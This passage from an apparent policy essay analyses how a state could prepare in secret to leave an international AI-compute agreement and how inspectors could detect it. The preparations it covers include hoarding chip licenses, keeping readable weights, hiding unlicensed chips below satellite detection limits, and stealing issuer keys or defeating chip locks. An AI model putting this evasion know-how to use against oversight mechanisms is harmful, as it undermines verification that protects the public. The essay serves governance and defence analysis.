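*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests making a pause in AI development strict enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a certain time to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. A and B could set limits on unlicensed chips in the same way.

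### Leaving openly and preparing in secret

Many treaties let a party leave openly if it gives notice. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote, requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the notice period was six months for the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, three months for its successor, New START, and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

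Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If a state outside the agreement started building one, a party could give notice and be free to respond by the time it was finished. Like MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires 12 months' notice and the removal of the leaver's large chip clusters. Its drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond the earlier withdrawal clauses they found.

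License length matters more during an open withdrawal if A may stop renewing on the day B gives notice. Under the monthly setting described earlier, B's chips would then stop after 37 to 67 days, when B would still be bound by the treaty under a three-month notice period. If A must keep renewing throughout the three months, the chips run for about 127 to 157 days under the monthly setting and 94 or 95 under the daily one. Most of that time is the notice period, so shortening the licenses would help A much less.

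Notice periods can also end in dispute. Finke recounts that North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed its decision before the notice ran out, and withdrew in 2003, claiming that it had only one day of the 1993 notice left to serve. Many other parties still don't recognize the withdrawal.

B gains more by preparing in secret than by giving notice first. It can do the slow work while A keeps renewing its licenses, then announce its departure when it no longer needs them. B's breakout time might be two years from the decision to leave, but B would be ready almost as soon as it made the announcement. A's useful warning is the time between the first sign it notices and the day B is ready.

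### Six ways to prepare

No state has tried to leave an agreement like this, so the lead times and costs below are rough judgments based on the published designs and proposals.

| Preparation | Lead time | Main cost | Visible signs | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving up licenses | One idle day for each day saved | Lost computing time | Declared chips that draw little power or report unused licenses | End dates on licenses; proof of use before renewal |
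| Keeping readable weights | Hours, once B has access to them | Almost nothing | Hardly any, unless an insider talks | Encryption from training onward; licenses on the chips as well |
| Holding unlicensed chips | None for chips hidden at the start; months for a new site | $1.5 billion for 50,000 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each | Gaps in sales records, power use, cooling equipment | Chip counts; tracking from the factory |
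| Building replacement chips | Years | Probably tens of billions of dollars | Factories and purchases of chipmaking machines | Factory inspections; limits on equipment sales |
| Training a substitute model | Weeks to months, depending on the chips | Computing time and researchers | Steady power use; researchers who vanish from public work | Limits on training; protection for whistleblowers |
| Obtaining keys or defeating the lock | Unknown, perhaps months to years | Up to $1 billion in Petrie's main scenario | Intrusions at the issuer; damaged or missing chips | Several issuers; seals and random inspections |

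If licenses measure use, B would save about 36 days' worth of licenses per chip by leaving every chip idle for a tenth of the year. It could also leave 100,000 chips idle all year and have a full year of licenses left for each.

Petrie's 2025 design makes such a reserve less convenient to keep, because a chip loses its unused allowance when it restarts. B would have to keep its idle chips switched on for the whole year, and an inspector could erase the reserve by restarting them.

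Keeping a readable copy of a model's weights is the hardest preparation to detect. A copy of a very large model fits on a few storage drives, takes hours to make and needs no power until B uses it. If B trained the model itself, A should assume that a copy exists and that only licenses on the chips could slow B down.

Other parties would therefore look next for unlicensed chips, many of which could be missing from public records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

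Large sites are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 chips as powerful as the H100 draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A thousand chips need only the kind of cooling unit found on hotels and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state works to conceal a site, others can't rule out its existence, even if it holds 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single public analysis, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better.

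B could also scatter its chips among many small sites and link them for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

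But scattering chips across many sites creates other signs. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a secret network with tens of thousands of nodes and technicians visiting each one, any of whom might report the network. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared. Under a similar rule, 50,000 chips would need more than 3,000 sites.

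Building replacement chips takes far longer and is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

But B could build a factory openly. Its chips could carry the same lock as imported ones, and inspectors at the factory could check that they do. B might later expel the inspectors and start making chips without the lock. These chips would reach data centers gradually, so this preparation matters more for a long confrontation than for the first months after a refusal.

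B wouldn't have to train a substitute model from scratch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways around a limit on training computation, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or use more computation when the model answers. Each could let B use fewer chips and leave fewer signs.

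Research on better training methods is even harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) selects 28 promising ways to check limits on research and puts those for covert projects in a separate group, but its ranking is based on informal judgments of cost and benefit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to work for a wide range of claims and notes their strong precedent.

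The remaining option is to obtain the issuer's keys or defeat the lock in the chips. Every license in the agreement between A and B needs two signatures, but B already holds one of the keys and would need to steal only A's. If there were five issuers and three had to sign, B would need to steal two keys. The theft might leave no trace for years, because B has no reason to use a stolen key until A refuses to sign a license. The first clear sign could be chips that keep running after their licenses should have expired.

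B would need chips to practice on before it could defeat the lock on large numbers of them. Chips that disappear, break unusually often or have damaged seals are therefore warning signs. Nobody has built and tested the strongest designs, so estimates of how long such an attack would take are guesses, and A would be unwise to rely on the longest ones.

### A state with 50,000 unlicensed chips

Suppose B has 1,000,000 licensed chips and 50,000 unlicensed ones, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. B wants a substitute for a restricted model, and training one takes 10^26 operations. Its unlicensed chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so they would finish in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

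B can keep using the restricted model on its licensed chips until they stop. If it starts training on the day A refuses renewal, and the licensed chips run for another 52 days, B is without such a model for only 6 days. If they run for 4.5 days, the gap is about 53 days. Starting earlier shortens or removes it:

| What B has done before the refusal | Gap if licensed chips run for 52 more days | Gap if they run for 4.5 more days |
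|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 days | 53 days |
| Started training 30 days earlier | None | 23 days |
| Started training 60 days earlier | None | None |
| Kept readable weights | None | None |

Shorter licenses help A only in the first two cases. In the hypothetical enforcement timeline earlier, A took 120 days to detect cheating, about twice as long as the training run. B could have finished the run before A had a reason to refuse renewal.

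Even without a gap, the refusal would leave B without most of its computing power. The 50,000 unlicensed chips are less than 5% of B's total, so B could run roughly one copy of the model for every 21 it could run before. Whether that is enough depends on what B wants the model for. A few thousand copies might be plenty to search A's networks for weaknesses, but not to serve B's whole economy.

The example also assumes that B can't use its licensed chips for the forbidden training as it leaves. Together, the million chips could train B's substitute in under three days, before any of them stopped, even under the daily setting. To prevent this, an agreement would need either a rule inside the chips that blocks such large runs or inspectors who are still on site after the refusal.

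Negotiators could use the same calculation to set a limit. To keep this breakout time above 180 days, they would have to hold B to about 16,000 unlicensed chips. Satellites begin to miss data centers not far below that size.

Any such limit would become outdated. If the number of unlicensed chips doubled, or a better method halved the computation needed, 58 days would become 29. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries that pause AI development together. One country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. A leader that took ten months to discover the cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

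Gan also finds that monitoring can deter cheating even when detection is uncertain. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of catching the cheater in time makes cheating no better than complying. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that fears a catastrophe would want much closer monitoring. Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates about real countries, but the model shows why the parties would need to recalculate breakout times regularly and inspect more often as those times get shorter.

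### Checking licenses, counting chips and testing lapses

Attestation can reveal saved-up licenses if, as Petrie proposes, chips must report how many they have used before each renewal. If A has issued 12 monthly licenses to a chip and the chip reports using seven, B has five in reserve. A can wait for B to use them up or demand that B delete them. B might have an innocent reason for the surplus, such as a quiet year at one data center, so the agreement should let B surrender unused licenses without penalty. The check fails if B has extracted the chip's private key, because B could then sign false reports.

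Inspectors can also check the chips in a building against the list of licensed chips. A missing chip is a warning even if its lock still works, because B may be taking it apart. Petrie proposes that regulators stop issuing licenses for missing chips. This works against a smuggler, but not against a state that has already unlocked the chips.

The count also has to include broken chips until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, as under MIRI's draft treaty. At the 5% annual failure rate used earlier, B could plausibly report 50,000 failures a year among a million chips, which is as many chips as its entire unlicensed stock in the example.

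Neither check proves that a chip would stop without a license. Inspectors can test this by withholding licenses from randomly chosen chips and watching whether they stop. In Petrie's 2025 design, they could restart a chip and see within minutes whether it runs without a license, because its allowance begins at zero. The test would take longer on a chip with licenses stored in memory, unless the inspectors removed those licenses first.

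Suppose inspectors test 299 randomly chosen chips and all of them stop. If 1% of the chips on the list would have kept running, each test had a 99% chance of picking one that stops, so the chance that all 299 would stop is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips on the list would keep running.

In a population of a million, 1% is still 10,000 chips. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to test 2,995 chips and find none that kept running. That is still a small share of B's chips, and each would be out of use only briefly.

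A learns nothing about undeclared chips from the test, because inspectors can draw a sample only from the list of declared chips. All 299 chips in the sample could stop as they should while 50,000 undeclared chips trained a model in another city. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would come from the same list.

Even for declared chips, the result holds only if B can't influence the selection or prepare the chosen chips. If B could switch the lock off and on, it could leave the lock on during inspections and switch it off after a refusal. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the chips on the spot and test them without B's engineers touching them. They might also take a few to a laboratory that both states trust. Repeating the tests would show whether the locks still work, but not whether B has found a way to defeat them later.

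### Whether the lever drives states to build their own supply

A's power to refuse renewal gives B a reason to obtain chips that A can't disable. If B does so, A's power weakens a little each year. India changed suppliers after a similar dispute, turning to France for fuel for its Tarapur nuclear plant. For AI, the most important case is China's chip industry.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, says Beijing is trying to forgo US chips to drive self-reliance. But Chinese firms still use many American chips, including some they rent abroad and some that were smuggled. In November, the US Commerce Department restricted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, according to Koopmanschap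 and Barten's figures.

American policymakers disagree about the effect of tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and others argue that they speed up China's path to self-reliance, while continued sales would keep it dependent. Their opponents want to use the American lead while it lasts. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the new rules in November. Analysts expected Huawei and others to keep investing heavily in domestic chips.

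Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that China's factories could matter as much as American policy. If the United States lets Chinese firms rent its chips through American cloud companies, its advantage in computing power would fall from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold in 2030, or to threefold if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under strict controls, the advantage in 2030 could be seventeenfold, or fivefold if China's expansion succeeds. The wide range of these projections shows how uncertain Chinese production is.

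China's effort to build its own chips began before anyone proposed expiring licenses and responds mainly to export controls and its own industrial policy, so it doesn't show that such licenses would cause a state to do the same. But the worry about remote control is real, as the Chinese regulator showed when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards the political objection to remote disabling as more serious than the technical one, because many states would not accept such concentrated leverage.

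A rough calculation suggests that licenses would more often add to a state's existing effort to make its own chips than start a new one. In the earlier example, a shutdown would cost B $6 billion. If B expected one every 20 years, the average loss would be $300 million a year, too little by itself to justify a chip industry costing tens of billions of dollars. But a state already building chip factories for other reasons might expand them, or resist putting locks in the chips they make. A license also threatens more than an export ban, which stops only new deliveries, because refusing to renew it would stop the chips B already has.

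Timing makes this worse for A. The estimates discussed earlier put widespread use of licensed chips between late 2031 and 2034, after Rhodium Group's scenarios end. If China's production grows quickly, its data centers may be full of domestic chips before licensed chips are common. A treaty would then need China to agree to put locks in its own chips, and China would presumably ask for equal power over American chips.

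The exemptions for essential services discussed earlier could reduce B's incentive to build a hidden reserve, because they would give B some insurance against a wrongful refusal. If B openly kept 16,000 unlicensed chips, the limit from the example, a training run on them would take about six months, provided B had no other unlicensed chips and no readable copy of the model.
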